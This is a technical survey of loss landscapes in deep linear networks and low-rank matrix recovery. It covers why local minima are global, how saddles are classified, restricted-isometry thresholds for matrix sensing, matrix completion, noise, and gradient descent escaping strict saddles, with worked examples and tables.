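Zhang extends the theorem to sums of several deep linear networks that share inputs and outputs. If such a sum has non-global local minima, so does a two-matrix network whose hidden width is the total of the separate bottleneck widths. Several narrow networks side by side therefore have no non-global local minima for any convex, differentiable loss if their bottleneck widths add up to at least the number of inputs and at least the number of outputs.

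### The squared loss without conditions on the data

The reduction leaves the two-matrix problem. For the squared loss, Baldi and Hornik had solved it only under conditions on the data, which Zhou and Liang removed. They replaced the inverse of XXᵀ with a pseudoinverse, a generalized inverse that exists for every matrix, and allowed eigenvalues of Σ to repeat. If an eigenvalue occurs m times, a critical point can capture any number of dimensions of its eigenspace, from 0 to m.

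The proof uses two kinds of perturbation. If the critical point includes a smaller eigenvalue but omits a larger one, the perturbation tilts an eigenvector, as in the 1989 proof. If the critical point includes the largest eigenvalues without skipping any, but W_2 is below its maximum possible rank, the perturbation increases the rank of W_2 by one.

After a change of basis in the hidden layer, we can assume in this second case that a column of W_2 is zero. Let ρ be the corresponding row of W_1, which has no effect on the output and may be large. Let u be an eigenvector of Σ that the network has not captured, with eigenvalue λ > 0. Put ε_2u in the empty column and add ε_1uᵀYX† to ρ, where X† is the pseudoinverse of X. The loss changes by

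−ε_1ε_2λ + ½ε_2²‖ρX + ε_1uᵀYX†X‖².

The term proportional to ε_2 alone is zero because of the gradient equation for W_2. The loss decreases if ε_2 is much smaller than ε_1.

The two step sizes have to differ because of ρ. In the running example, let W_2 = diag(√3, 0, 0), and let W_1 have rows (√3, 0, 0), (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). This is a critical point with product diag(3, 0, 0). Perturbing along u_2 with ε_1 = ε_2 = ε raises the loss by about 8.5ε², because connecting the idle hidden unit to the output also adds a 5ε entry to the product. With ε_2 = ε_1/10, the loss falls by about 0.275ε_1².

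For deeper networks, Zhou and Liang found descent directions at two classes of critical points but could not handle the rest, because they did not know how to perturb the middle matrices. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* completes the proof by combining the two-matrix theorem with the reduction. Every local minimum of a deep linear network with the squared loss is therefore global, for any data, depth and widths.

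To be a saddle, a critical point must also have an ascent direction, and Zhou and Liang proved this only where the network's output is not zero. The remaining case follows from the random changes in the 2017 paper. If X is not zero, we can stop making changes as soon as the product of the matrices and X becomes nonzero, and the same comparison of two signs shows that one sign raises the loss. If X is zero, the loss is constant, so every point is a global minimum. For the squared loss, every critical point that is not a global minimum is therefore a saddle, without any conditions.

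In 2026, Lejay and colleagues gave another proof that local minima are global. They work with matrices of a fixed rank and follow explicit paths along which the rank rises, instead of using the Hessian. Their only assumption, that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others, is weaker than Kawaguchi's conditions. They describe it as weaker than the assumptions in earlier work, but Zhang's result has none.

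### Two origins of critical points

These proofs show that local minima are global but don't make it obvious why. Trager and colleagues looked for a geometric reason by asking where each critical point comes from. They call a critical point pure if its product A is a critical point of f on the set of reachable matrices, and spurious, as defined in the first section, if A is not.

At a pure critical point, any other weights with the same product A also give a critical point, whereas at a spurious one, other weights with the same product may have a nonzero gradient. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) works out a small case in which the target for the product of two 2 × 2 matrices is the identity. The critical points are the factorisations of the identity, the point where both matrices are zero, and a four-dimensional family in which both matrices have rank 1. The products in this family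 are projections uuᵀ onto a line. These points are all spurious because uuᵀ also factors as I times uuᵀ, and at those weights the gradient with respect to the second factor is uuᵀ − I, which is not zero.

To classify critical points in general, Trager and colleagues calculated which changes to A the weights can produce to first order. With a bottleneck of width r, the answer depends only on the rank of A:

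- If A has rank r, the weights can produce every first-order change that keeps A in the reachable set. Any critical point here is pure, and it is a minimum, maximum or saddle exactly when A is one for f on the reachable set.
- If A has rank below r and G is not zero, arbitrarily close weights with the same product have a nonzero gradient. The point is a saddle by the general lemma on loss-preserving perturbations.

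They prove the second statement by modifying Zhang's rank-one changes. Their version does not require f to be convex, and it rules out local maxima. So for a smooth convex f, every non-global local minimum is pure. The network's training loss has such a minimum if and only if f has a non-global local minimum on the set of matrices of rank at most r. Without a bottleneck, this set contains every matrix, so the convex f has no non-global local minima on it. This recovers Laurent and von Brecht's theorem for smooth convex losses.

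The same analysis shows that if the best product has rank r, the weights that produce it form 2^b separate pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r. In the running example with one hidden unit, the global minima are W_2 = (c, 0, 0)ᵀ and W_1 = (3/c, 0, 0), where c can be any nonzero number. They form two pieces, one with c positive and one with c negative. Adding a second hidden layer of width 1 would give four pieces.

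### Counting the directions of descent

For the squared loss, the problem now reduces to studying the squared distance from a target matrix to the matrices of rank at most r. The change of variables described in the section on 1989 puts the loss in this form whenever XXᵀ is invertible. *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties* (2025) covers the case where XXᵀ is not invertible, using a change of variables that turns XXᵀ into a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros.

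Trager and colleagues proved that if the target has m distinct positive singular values, the squared distance to it has exactly m!/(r!(m − r)!) critical points among the matrices of rank r, one for each choice of r singular values to keep. They also found that the index of each critical point, which is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, equals the number of pairs consisting of a kept singular value and a larger omitted one. Only the critical point that keeps the r largest singular values has index 0, so it is the only local minimum.

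For the running example with one hidden unit, the theorem gives three critical points.

| Product A | Loss | Larger singular values omitted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 0, 0) | 2.5 | none | 0 |
| diag(0, 2, 0) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| diag(0, 0, 1) | 6.5 | 3 and 2 | 2 |

The zero matrix is missing because its rank is below 1. It is a critical point because of the parameterisation, and the lemma already shows that it is a saddle.

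We can check the index of the second point by hand. Take W_2 = (0, 1, 0)ᵀ and W_1 = (0, 2, 0), and change the first entries of the two matrices from 0 to a and b. The product then has ab in the corner where the target has 3, and it has two new off-diagonal entries, 2a and b. The loss is

½(ab − 3)² + ½(4a² + b²) + ½.

The Hessian in a and b has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 1). Its determinant is 4 − 9 = −5, so it has one negative eigenvalue, about −0.85. Using the third entries instead replaces each −3 with −1, so the determinant is 4 − 1 = 3 and both eigenvalues are positive. In general, each pair of a kept singular value σ_j and an omitted one σ_i gives a 2 × 2 block with determinant σ_j² − σ_i², which has a negative eigenvalue exactly when σ_i is larger. The 1989 tilt towards a larger eigenvector lowers the loss by moving within one of these blocks.

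### Changing the loss

The number of critical points and their indices are the same for almost every target. Trager and colleagues stress that this is unusual, and illustrate it by comparing a circle with an ellipse. The distance from a fixed point to a circle has two critical points, the nearest and the farthest, unless the fixed point is the centre. For an ellipse there can be two or four, depending on which side of a certain curve in the plane the fixed point lies. If the fixed point is near the middle of the ellipse, the distance has two local minima, one on each side. The matrices of bounded rank behave like the circle if we measure distance by the sum of squared entries, but generally behave like the ellipse if we measure it differently.

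A small change to the running example produces non-global minima. Keep one hidden unit and the target diag(3, 2, 1), but multiply the squared errors in the off-diagonal entries by a constant w. The loss is still a convex quadratic function of A, and w = 1 gives back the ordinary squared loss. Consider weights u = W_2 and v = W_1 near the critical point with product diag(0, 2, 0), so that u_2v_2 is about 2. Growing the first diagonal entry to u_1v_1 lowers the loss by at most 3u_1v_1. It also creates the off-diagonal entries u_1v_2 and u_2v_1, which cost

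½w(u_1²v_2² + u_2²v_1²) ≥ w u_2v_2 |u_1v_1| ≈ 2w|u_1v_1|.

With w = 1, tilting works because it can remove more loss than it adds. If w is greater than 1.5, tilting always adds more loss than it removes. The same is true of the third diagonal entry, where tilting removes at most u_3v_3. The point is then a local minimum with loss 5, although the global minimum is still 2.5. If w is greater than 3, the point with product diag(0, 0, 1) and loss 6.5 also becomes a local minimum.

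Trager and colleagues tested how common this is with random quadratic losses on 3 × 3 matrices of rank 1. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew a target matrix and a 9 × 9 matrix, both with random integer entries between −10 and 10. The 9 × 9 matrix mixed the nine entries of the error before they were squared and summed. They used the algebra program Macaulay2 to find the critical points, then counted the real ones and the local minima among them.

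| Local minima | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | 30% |
| 2 | 1,005 | 50% |
| 3 | 365 | 18% |
| 4 | 33 | 2% |

The number of real critical points ranged from 3 to 13 and was most often 5. About 70% of these losses had more than one local minimum, although every loss was convex and quadratic in A. By the result on pure critical points, a linear network with one hidden unit has non-global local minima whenever the matrix problem does. The researchers call the experiment rudimentary, and randomly mixing all nine entries changes the problem much more than most practical losses would. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often training encounters non-global local minima, but it shows that they are not rare among quadratic losses.

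Algebraic geometry also gives the number of critical points, counting complex ones. The ordinary squared distance has 3, and almost every change of coordinates, however slight, raises the number to 39. But a slight change need not create a non-global minimum. In the weighted example, the point with product diag(0, 2, 0) remains a saddle until w passes 1.5, the ratio of the omitted singular value 3 to the kept value 2. If these singular values were 2.1 and 2, a weight just over 1.05 would be enough. The squared loss is therefore least robust when the target has nearly equal singular values on either side of the rank limit.

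Wendin and Altafini's survey also notes that bottlenecks can introduce local minima when the loss is not quadratic. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their input to a fixed power. If such a network is too narrow, there is a convex loss for which it has local minima that are not global.

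## Low-rank matrix factorisation and recovery, from 2016

The proofs so far construct a descent direction from singular vectors or inactive hidden units. In 2016, researchers working on a related problem, the recovery of a low-rank matrix from incomplete data, began to use a more direct perturbation. They move the current weights along the difference between them and weights that solve the problem. The argument does not need the exact form of the critical points, so it still works when the data are only indirect measurements of the matrix.

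### A perturbation that points at the solution

Let M* be a symmetric n × n matrix with rank at most r and no negative eigenvalues. Mathematicians call a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues positive semidefinite. We can write M* as U*U*ᵀ for some n × r matrix U*, and look for it by minimising

F(U) = ½‖UUᵀ − M*‖²

over all n × r matrices U. This is a linear network with two matrices and identity inputs, in which one matrix must be the transpose of the other. Burer and Monteiro proposed the factorisation in 2003 as a cheap way to optimise over large positive semidefinite matrices.

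The solution is not unique, because U*R gives the same product as U* for any orthogonal matrix R. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, therefore choose the R that brings U*R closest to U, and then define

Δ = U − U*R.

Moving from U along −Δ leads straight to a global minimum. To see how the loss behaves along this line, write E = UUᵀ − M* for the error. Replacing U by U + tΔ adds t(UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ) + t²ΔΔᵀ to the product, so at t = 0 the loss has

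- slope ⟨∇F, Δ⟩ = ⟨E, UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ⟩, and
- second derivative ‖UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ‖² + 2⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩.

Since U − Δ = U*R, we also have (U − Δ)(U − Δ)ᵀ = M*. Expanding this gives UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ = E + ΔΔᵀ. The slope is then ‖E‖² + ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩, and the second derivative is ‖E‖² + 4⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ + ‖ΔΔᵀ‖². Eliminating ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ between the two leaves

second derivative along Δ = ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3‖E‖² + 4⟨∇F, Δ⟩.

The last term vanishes at a critical point. It remains to show that ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² is at most 2‖E‖², and this is where the choice of R matters. Bringing U*R as close as possible to U means making the trace of UᵀU*R as large as possible, and the best R turns UᵀU*R into a positive semidefinite matrix. Expanding the error then gives

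‖E‖² = 2 tr(UᵀU*R ΔᵀΔ) + ‖ΔᵀΔ/√2 − √2 UᵀΔ‖² + ½‖ΔΔᵀ‖².

The first term is non-negative because it is the trace of a product of two positive semidefinite matrices, and the second is a sum of squares. So ‖E‖² ≥ ½‖ΔΔᵀ‖², as required. ∎

At a critical point, the second derivative along Δ is therefore at most −‖E‖², so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue unless UUᵀ = M*. By another inequality in the same paper, ‖E‖² is at least about 0.83σ‖Δ‖², where σ is the r-th largest eigenvalue of M*, so the negative eigenvalue is at most about −0.83σ.

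The scalar case is easy to check. With M* = 1 the loss is ½(u² − 1)², and its second derivative is 6u² − 2. For u ≥ 0 the nearer solution is 1, so Δ = u − 1, and the identity reads

(6u² − 2)(u − 1)² = (u − 1)⁴ − 3(u² − 1)² + 8u(u² − 1)(u − 1),

which holds for every u. At the critical point u = 0 it becomes −2 = 1 − 3. Alignment is essential. At u = −0.9, measuring from the farther solution 1 would give ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≈ 13, while 2‖E‖² is only about 0.07.

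In this scalar example, u = 0 is a local maximum, not a saddle. Papers in this field often call any critical point with a negative Hessian eigenvalue a "strict saddle", even if it is a maximum. The distinction rarely matters for larger matrices. At a nonzero critical point, the parabola argument in the first section shows that multiplying U by a factor near 1 raises the loss. At U = 0, moving one column to tv, where v is a unit vector with M*v = 0, raises the loss by ½t⁴. Such a v exists whenever M* has rank below n, so U = 0 is a true saddle in the low-rank case.

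For M* = diag(3, 2, 1), the target of the running example, with r = 3, the point U = diag(√3, 0, 0) is critical with loss 2.5. Here R is the identity matrix and −Δ = diag(0, √2, 1). A step of t along −Δ changes the loss to 2.5(1 − t²)², which falls to 0 at t = 1. The second derivative at t = 0 is −10, which matches the identity's value of 5 − 3 × 5.

When M* is fully known but has rank above r, no U* of the right shape exists, so the 2017 paper uses the best rank-r approximation instead. Its proof then requires the r-th eigenvalue of M* to be at least 15 times the next one, whereas the tilting argument from 1989 requires no such gap. Using Δ has an advantage when M* is not fully known.

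### Seeing the matrix through linear measurements

In matrix sensing, the data consist of m numbers b_i = ⟨A_i, M*⟩, where the A_i are known matrices. Phase retrieval, which reconstructs a signal from the magnitudes of its measurements, is an example. The loss is

F(U) = (1/2m) Σ (⟨A_i, UUᵀ⟩ − b_i)² = ½q(E), where q(B) = (1/m) Σ ⟨A_i, B⟩².

If q(B) were equal to ‖B‖² for every B, this would be the previous problem. With fewer measurements than unknown entries that is impossible, since some nonzero matrices produce only zero measurements. But q need only behave well on matrices of low rank. The restricted isometry constant δ is the smallest number for which

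(1 − δ)‖B‖² ≤ q(B) ≤ (1 + δ)‖B‖²

holds for every B of rank at most 2r. The limit is 2r because E is the difference of two matrices of rank at most r. If the A_i have independent, normally distributed entries, then a number of measurements proportional to nr/δ² is enough to reach a given δ with high probability.

The derivation of the identity used only the rules of inner products, so it carries over with q in place of the sum of squares:

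second derivative along Δ = q(ΔΔᵀ) − 3q(E) + 4⟨∇F, Δ⟩.

At a critical point this is at most

(1 + δ)‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ (2 + 2δ − 3 + 3δ)‖E‖² = −(1 − 5δ)‖E‖².

If δ is below 1/5, the second derivative is negative unless E = 0, so every local minimum recovers M* exactly. In 2017 Ge and colleagues stated their theorem for δ = 1/10. This smaller constant allows a quantitative version of the result. Where the gradient is small, either the Hessian has a clearly negative eigenvalue or U is close to a solution. Algorithms that escape such saddles therefore reach a solution in polynomial time.

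The threshold of 1/5 first appeared a year earlier, in Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro's *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery* (2016). They took the columns of Δ one at a time and combined the resulting second derivatives with a separate estimate from the gradient. They also ran gradient descent on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 1 to 20 with random Gaussian measurements. It began to succeed at about m = 2nr measurements. For rank 5 that is 1,000, while a symmetric matrix of that size has 5,050 separate entries. Random starting weights worked as well as an initial estimate based on the singular value decomposition. This fits the theorem, although 20 runs per setting could easily miss a rare bad minimum.

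### From one fifth to one half

The ratio κ = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) bounds how much more strongly the measurements respond to one low-rank matrix than to another of the same size. The condition δ < 1/5 means κ < 3/2. According to *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues, 2018), linear maps from real applications usually have κ between 100 and 10,000, so the theorem covers little beyond well-spread random measurements.

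They then asked how far the condition could be relaxed, and found a limit with a 2 × 2 example. The target is diag(1, 0), r is 1, and U is a column (x, y)ᵀ. Let a and d be the diagonal entries of E and b its off-diagonal entry. Three measurements give the loss

2a² + 2ad + 2d² + 6b²,

where we leave out the usual factor of ½. This always lies between ‖E‖² and 3‖E‖², so κ = 3 and δ = 1/2. At x = 0, y = 1/√2 the loss is 3/2, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 8. In 100,000 runs of stochastic gradient descent from random starting weights, each with 1,000 steps, about 12% failed to find the solution, and the failures collected around this point.

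The point is a non-strict saddle. The 2018 paper calls it a local minimum, but calculates only the gradient and the Hessian. If we move x away from 0 and keep y² = ½ − 2x², the loss falls from 3/2 to 3/2 − 6x⁴. Solving for the zeros of the gradient also shows that every local minimum of this loss is global.

Replacing 6b² by 6.6b², so that the off-diagonal entry counts 10% more, turns the flat saddle into a strict local minimum with loss 3/2. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0.6 and 8. The ratio κ rises to 3.3 and δ to about 0.53. A smaller increase in the weight brings δ as close to 1/2 as we like. So 1/2 is also the limit for local minima, but the known counterexample at exactly 1/2 is only a flat saddle.

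The calculation with Δ tests a single direction and assumes the worst case in each inequality. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019) used a different method to close the gap between 1/5 and 1/2 in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*. They fixed a target zzᵀ and a wrong answer x, then searched for the measurements with the smallest δ that make x a critical point with no negative Hessian eigenvalue. Computing δ for given measurements is NP-hard in general, but this search is a convex problem because both conditions are linear in the matrix that defines q. For r = 1, they solved a simplified version by hand and showed that the smallest δ over all pairs x and z is 1/2, so no counterexample exists below that value.

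They also proved that, when δ is at least 0.787, an algorithm recovers a rank-one target if it starts with a loss below (1 − δ)² times the loss at zero, never increases the loss, and ends at a point without negative curvature. For δ = 0.9, the starting loss must be below 1% of the loss at zero, so the guarantee requires a good initial guess.

Zhang (2021), in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*, extended the threshold of 1/2 to targets of every rank r below n. (This is Richard Zhang, the first author of the 2018 and 2019 papers, not Li Zhang, whose theorem on bottlenecks appears in the previous section.)

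### An unused column

In practice the rank r* of the target is usually unknown, so people choose a larger search rank r, the number of columns of U, and some columns may be redundant. Burer and Monteiro used this redundancy to test for global optimality without any condition on the measurements.

Let F(U) = f(UUᵀ), where f is any convex, differentiable function, and let G be the gradient of f at UUᵀ. Suppose that U has linearly dependent columns, so that Uw = 0 for some unit vector w. For any vector v, replace U by U + tvwᵀ. The product becomes

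UUᵀ + t(Uw vᵀ + v(Uw)ᵀ) + t²vvᵀ = UUᵀ + t²vvᵀ,

because Uw = 0. The loss therefore changes by t²vᵀGv plus terms that shrink faster than t². At a local minimum, vᵀGv cannot be negative for any v, so G is positive semidefinite. The gradient of F is 2GU, which must be zero, so ⟨G, UUᵀ⟩ = 0. For any positive semidefinite matrix Z, convexity now gives

f(Z) ≥ f(UUᵀ) + ⟨G, Z − UUᵀ⟩ = f(UUᵀ) + ⟨G, Z⟩ ≥ f(UUᵀ).

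So UUᵀ is the best positive semidefinite matrix of any rank, not only of rank r. ∎

The argument needs a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, but not necessarily a local minimum. Dependent columns alone are not enough, since U = 0 also has them and is usually a saddle. The argument resembles the one for deep networks that changes the weights without changing the loss, which also relies on an unused hidden direction. In deep networks, however, the matrices on the two sides can vary freely and G has to be zero, whereas here G may be nonzero and positive semidefinite. For example, if the target is diag(3, 2, −1), the best positive semidefinite matrix is diag(3, 2, 0), where G = diag(0, 0, 1).

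The test can be applied after training. If a critical point U has dependent columns and the loss has no negative curvature there, U is a global minimum. When r ≥ n, every local minimum is known to be global before training, for any convex, differentiable f, because either the columns of U are dependent, or U is square and invertible and GU = 0 forces G to be zero.

An extra column also removes the obstruction in the 2018 example. With a second column (t, 0)ᵀ beside (0, 1/√2)ᵀ, the loss is 3/2 − 3t² + 2t⁴, so the point at t = 0, which was flat to second order with one column, now has a descent direction. Zhang observed the same effect in a 4 × 4 version of the example, where stochastic gradient descent failed in 11 of 100 runs with r = 1 and in none with r = 2.

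For a target of rank r* and a search rank r below n, his general theorem states that every critical point without negative curvature is a solution if

δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/r)),

where δ now covers matrices of rank up to r + r*. He also constructed counterexamples for every δ from 1/(1 + 1/√(r − r* + 1)) upwards. The two bounds agree when r = r*, where both are 1/2, and when r* = 1. For a rank-one target, the threshold rises from 1/2 with one column to 2/3 with four and about 0.91 with a hundred. In between there is a gap. With r* = 2 and r = 4, for example, the guarantee holds below about 0.59 and the counterexamples begin at about 0.63.

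*Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization* (2022) covers losses other than the squared loss, with κ now the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of f. Extra columns remove the non-global local minima if r > ¼(κ − 1)²r*, which for the squared loss is the 2021 condition in another form. The condition can hold for any finite κ, but the required r grows quickly. It is more than 20 times the true rank when κ = 10 and about 2,450 times when κ = 100, a rank that usually exceeds n and leaves only the case r ≥ n.

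These theorems also require δ to stay small up to rank r + r*, which is harder to satisfy as r grows. Zhang calls this an important caveat. The ordinary isometry condition is a poor fit for phase retrieval, where each A_i is the rank-one matrix a_ia_iᵀ, so researchers use weaker conditions. *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (2025) shows that extra columns help for this problem too. A simplified form of its argument requires (r + 2)α > 2L, where α and L are lower and upper bounds on the response of the measurements. Gaussian measurements do not meet this requirement at r = 1, so the one-column case needs a finer analysis.

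### Observing only some of the entries

In matrix completion, each measurement reveals one entry of M*. For example, a film service may use the ratings its customers have given to predict the rest. No restricted isometry condition can hold, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank 1, yet all its measurements are zero.

Two additions repair the argument. The first is an assumption about the target, called incoherence: no row of U* is much longer than the average row. Without it the task is hopeless. If the nonzero part of M* is a small block in one corner, a random sample will probably contain only zeros. The second is a change to the loss. Incoherence of the target does not stop training from visiting a U with a few very long rows, for which the sampled error says little about the true error. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*,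 therefore add a regulariser, a penalty term that discourages such weights:

λ Σ max(‖U_i‖ − α, 0)⁴,

where U_i is row i of U. The penalty is zero as long as every row is shorter than α, and the solution satisfies this, so the penalty does not move the answer. If the longest row of U is several times longer than α, the pull of the penalty towards zero is stronger than any outward push from the data, and the gradient cannot vanish. All critical points therefore have rows of moderate length, and for such U the sampled error is reliable.

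The main part of their proof shows why arguments that avoid eigenvectors are so useful. For a rank-one target zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1 and all entries visible, every critical point x is an eigenvector of zzᵀ, and one could examine the eigenvectors in turn, as in 1989. With missing entries, the equation for the critical points has no such simple solution. Ge and colleagues instead use three inner products:

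1. The gradient is zero along x, which gives ⟨x, z⟩² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. The second derivative along z is not negative, which gives ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, z⟩² ≥ 1. Since ⟨x, z⟩² ≤ ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3.
3. The gradient is zero along z, which gives ⟨x, z⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. By the first two steps ⟨x, z⟩ is not zero, so ‖x‖ = 1. The first step then gives x = z or x = −z.

Each step starts from a sum over a matrix's entries. If we observe each entry independently with probability p, the sum over the observed entries is close to p times the full sum, so the conclusions still hold with a small error. An analysis near the solution then removes that error.

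Under the theorem, every local minimum of the penalised loss recovers M* exactly with high probability, provided that p is at least a constant times max(μ⁶κ¹⁶r⁴, μ⁴κ⁴r⁶) log²n/n. Here μ measures incoherence and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of U*. The high powers of μ, κ and r make this condition demanding. Convex methods need observations only in proportion to nr, up to factors of μ² and log²n, but they store all n² entries of the matrix, while U has only nr entries.

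A condition on sampling is necessary. Take the target xxᵀ with x = (1, ε, 1), and suppose we observe every entry except the one in row 1, column 3, and its mirror image. The observed entries determine the missing one because the middle coordinate links the other two, but this link is weak when ε is small. For small ε, the point (1, 0, −1) has zero gradient and a positive definite Hessian (all eigenvalues positive), so it is a local minimum. Its loss is 2ε² + ½ε⁴, which is only about 0.02 when ε = 0.1, yet it gives −1 for the missing entry, whose true value is 1. The penalty would not remove this minimum, because all its entries are of moderate size.

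*Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) uses the same mechanism on a large scale. It starts with a target for which many combinations of signs fit the observed entries equally well, then perturbs the target so that only one of them fits exactly. The others remain as strict local minima, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

The 2017 paper brought sensing, completion and a third problem into one framework by keeping Δ as the only direction. If the loss contains a penalty Q, the identity gains two terms:

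D²Q(Δ) − 4⟨∇Q, Δ⟩,

where D²Q(Δ) is the second derivative of Q along Δ. The proof has to show that critical points lie in a region where the measurements nearly preserve size, that the main terms are clearly negative there, and that the two extra terms are too small to cancel them. For completion this lowered the required p to about μ³κ⁸r⁴ log n/n, in a slightly different definition of μ. The third problem is robust principal component analysis, in which someone has corrupted a small share of the entries by arbitrary amounts. Ge and colleagues fix the best guess of the corruption for the current U, and what remains is an ordinary factorisation problem.

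For a target M* that is not symmetric, the model is UVᵀ, as in the linear networks of the earlier sections. Stacking U on top of V gives one tall matrix W, which turns the problem into one about the symmetric product WWᵀ. The measurements depend only on the off-diagonal blocks of WWᵀ, which are UVᵀ and its transpose. The diagonal blocks can be huge, because multiplying U by 100 and dividing V by 100 leaves UVᵀ unchanged. A penalty on the imbalance, ‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖², controls them. The restricted isometry constant of the combined problem is at most twice the original one, so the same proof works for δ up to 1/20. When the whole matrix is observed, the two-layer theorem rules out non-global local minima without the penalty.

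### Noise and extra columns

Real measurements contain errors. If b_i = ⟨A_i, M*⟩ + w_i, the minimum of the loss moves away from M*, and at best every local minimum stays close to M*. For independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s and δ < 1/10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues state that every local minimum satisfies ‖UUᵀ − M*‖ ≤ 20s√(log n/m). This bound, which later papers repeat, cannot be right for large matrices, because U has roughly nr free entries and a least-squares fit with that many unknowns has an error of about s√(nr/m). The bound of Ge and colleagues, of order s√(nr log m/m), has the expected form.

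The rank-deficient argument also survives noise, and here δ need only be below 1. Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, apply it with the squared loss ½‖𝒜(UUᵀ − M*) − w‖², where 𝒜 lists the measurements of a matrix, scaled so that ‖𝒜(B)‖² plays the role of q(B). If U has dependent columns and no negative curvature, UUᵀ is optimal among all positive semidefinite matrices, so moving towards M* cannot lower the loss. With E = UUᵀ − M*, this means

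‖𝒜(E)‖² ≤ ⟨w, 𝒜(E)⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖𝒜(E)‖.

Hence ‖𝒜(E)‖ ≤ ‖w‖, and the isometry condition gives ‖E‖ ≤ ‖w‖/√(1 − δ). Such points are rare in practice because the spare columns of U tend to fit some of the noise, so U ends up with full rank.

For critical points of full rank, Shi and Ma bound the distance between the noisy solution and a matching critical point of the noiseless problem. The bound is proportional to ‖w‖ and grows without limit as a ratio ρ approaches 1 − δ. The numerator of ρ is the size of the most negative eigenvalue of the gradient G restricted to directions perpendicular to the columns of U, or zero if there is none. The denominator is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of UUᵀ. Two solutions with the same number of columns can therefore differ in their sensitivity to noise, although sensitivity generally increases with the number of columns. A training method that steers towards solutions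 with small ρ reduced the measured sensitivity by 18–29% for evenly spread measurements and by 87–89% for measurements that respond weakly in some directions. If r exceeds r*, the noiseless critical point has too high a rank to equal M*, so the result does not directly bound the noisy solution's distance from M*.

*Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (2026) gives the strongest recent result, which covers noise and surplus columns together. It avoids this dependence on the number of columns by adding weight decay, a penalty on the size of the factors. For the right factors, this penalty equals the sum of the singular values of their product, so the problem is a factorised version of the matrix LASSO, an older convex method. The conditions on δ and the error bound have the best possible dependence on r and r*. When the penalty matches the noise level, the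 recovery error is statistically optimal and does not increase if the search rank exceeds the true rank.

*Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (2026) shows that recovery is guaranteed at any global minimum if the isometry constant δ is below a threshold that depends only on the ratio k/r*, where k is the rank up to which the isometry condition holds. The convex method has the same threshold. Once δ exceeds it by 1/r*, the guarantee fails at every global minimum for some noiseless problems, so better optimisation would not help.

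## Strict and non-strict saddles, and how they slow training

If every saddle has a descent direction, training need not stop at one permanently, but it may still spend a long time nearby. The delay depends mainly on whether the loss begins to fall at second order, as at a strict saddle, or only at a higher order.

### Waiting times near the origin

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The weights move continuously, with velocity equal to the negative gradient. Gradient descent with a small step size η needs about T/η steps to go as far as gradient flow does in time T.

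Start all the weights of ½(ab − 1)² or ½(abc − 1)² at the same small positive value s. By symmetry they stay equal, and

- ds/dt = s(1 − s²) with two weights,
- ds/dt = s²(1 − s³) with three.

With two weights, s grows exponentially near the origin because its speed is proportional to s. With three weights, its speed is proportional to s², so s barely moves while it is small. Integrating the two equations gives about 4 time units for s to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 with two weights and about 98 with three. Almost all of the 98 comes from the 1/s term in the integral, which falls from 100 to 2.

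| Starting value of each weight | Time to reach 0.5, two weights | Three weights | Four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 98 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.4 | 998 | 500,000 |

Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds 2.3 time units to the escape time with two weights, but multiplies it by 10 with three weights and by 100 with four.

### Gradient descent and strict saddles

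Near the origin of the two-weight loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies a + b by about 1 + η and a − b by about 1 − η. The weights therefore move away from the origin unless they start with a = −b, in which case they shrink to it. These starting points form a line, which has zero area in the plane, so a random start almost never lies on it.

Jason Lee and colleagues generalized this observation in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016). They proved that gradient descent from a random start converges with probability one to a local minimum, unless the loss falls without limit. The theorem assumes that:

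- the function is twice continuously differentiable,
- every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle,
- the gradient is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most a constant K times the distance moved, and
- the step size is constant and below 1/K.

Near a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue λ, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the displacement along the corresponding eigenvector by about 1 + η|λ|. The points from which gradient descent stays near the saddle therefore lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume. The bound on the step size makes each step an invertible map, so the set of starting points that eventually reach this surface also has zero volume.

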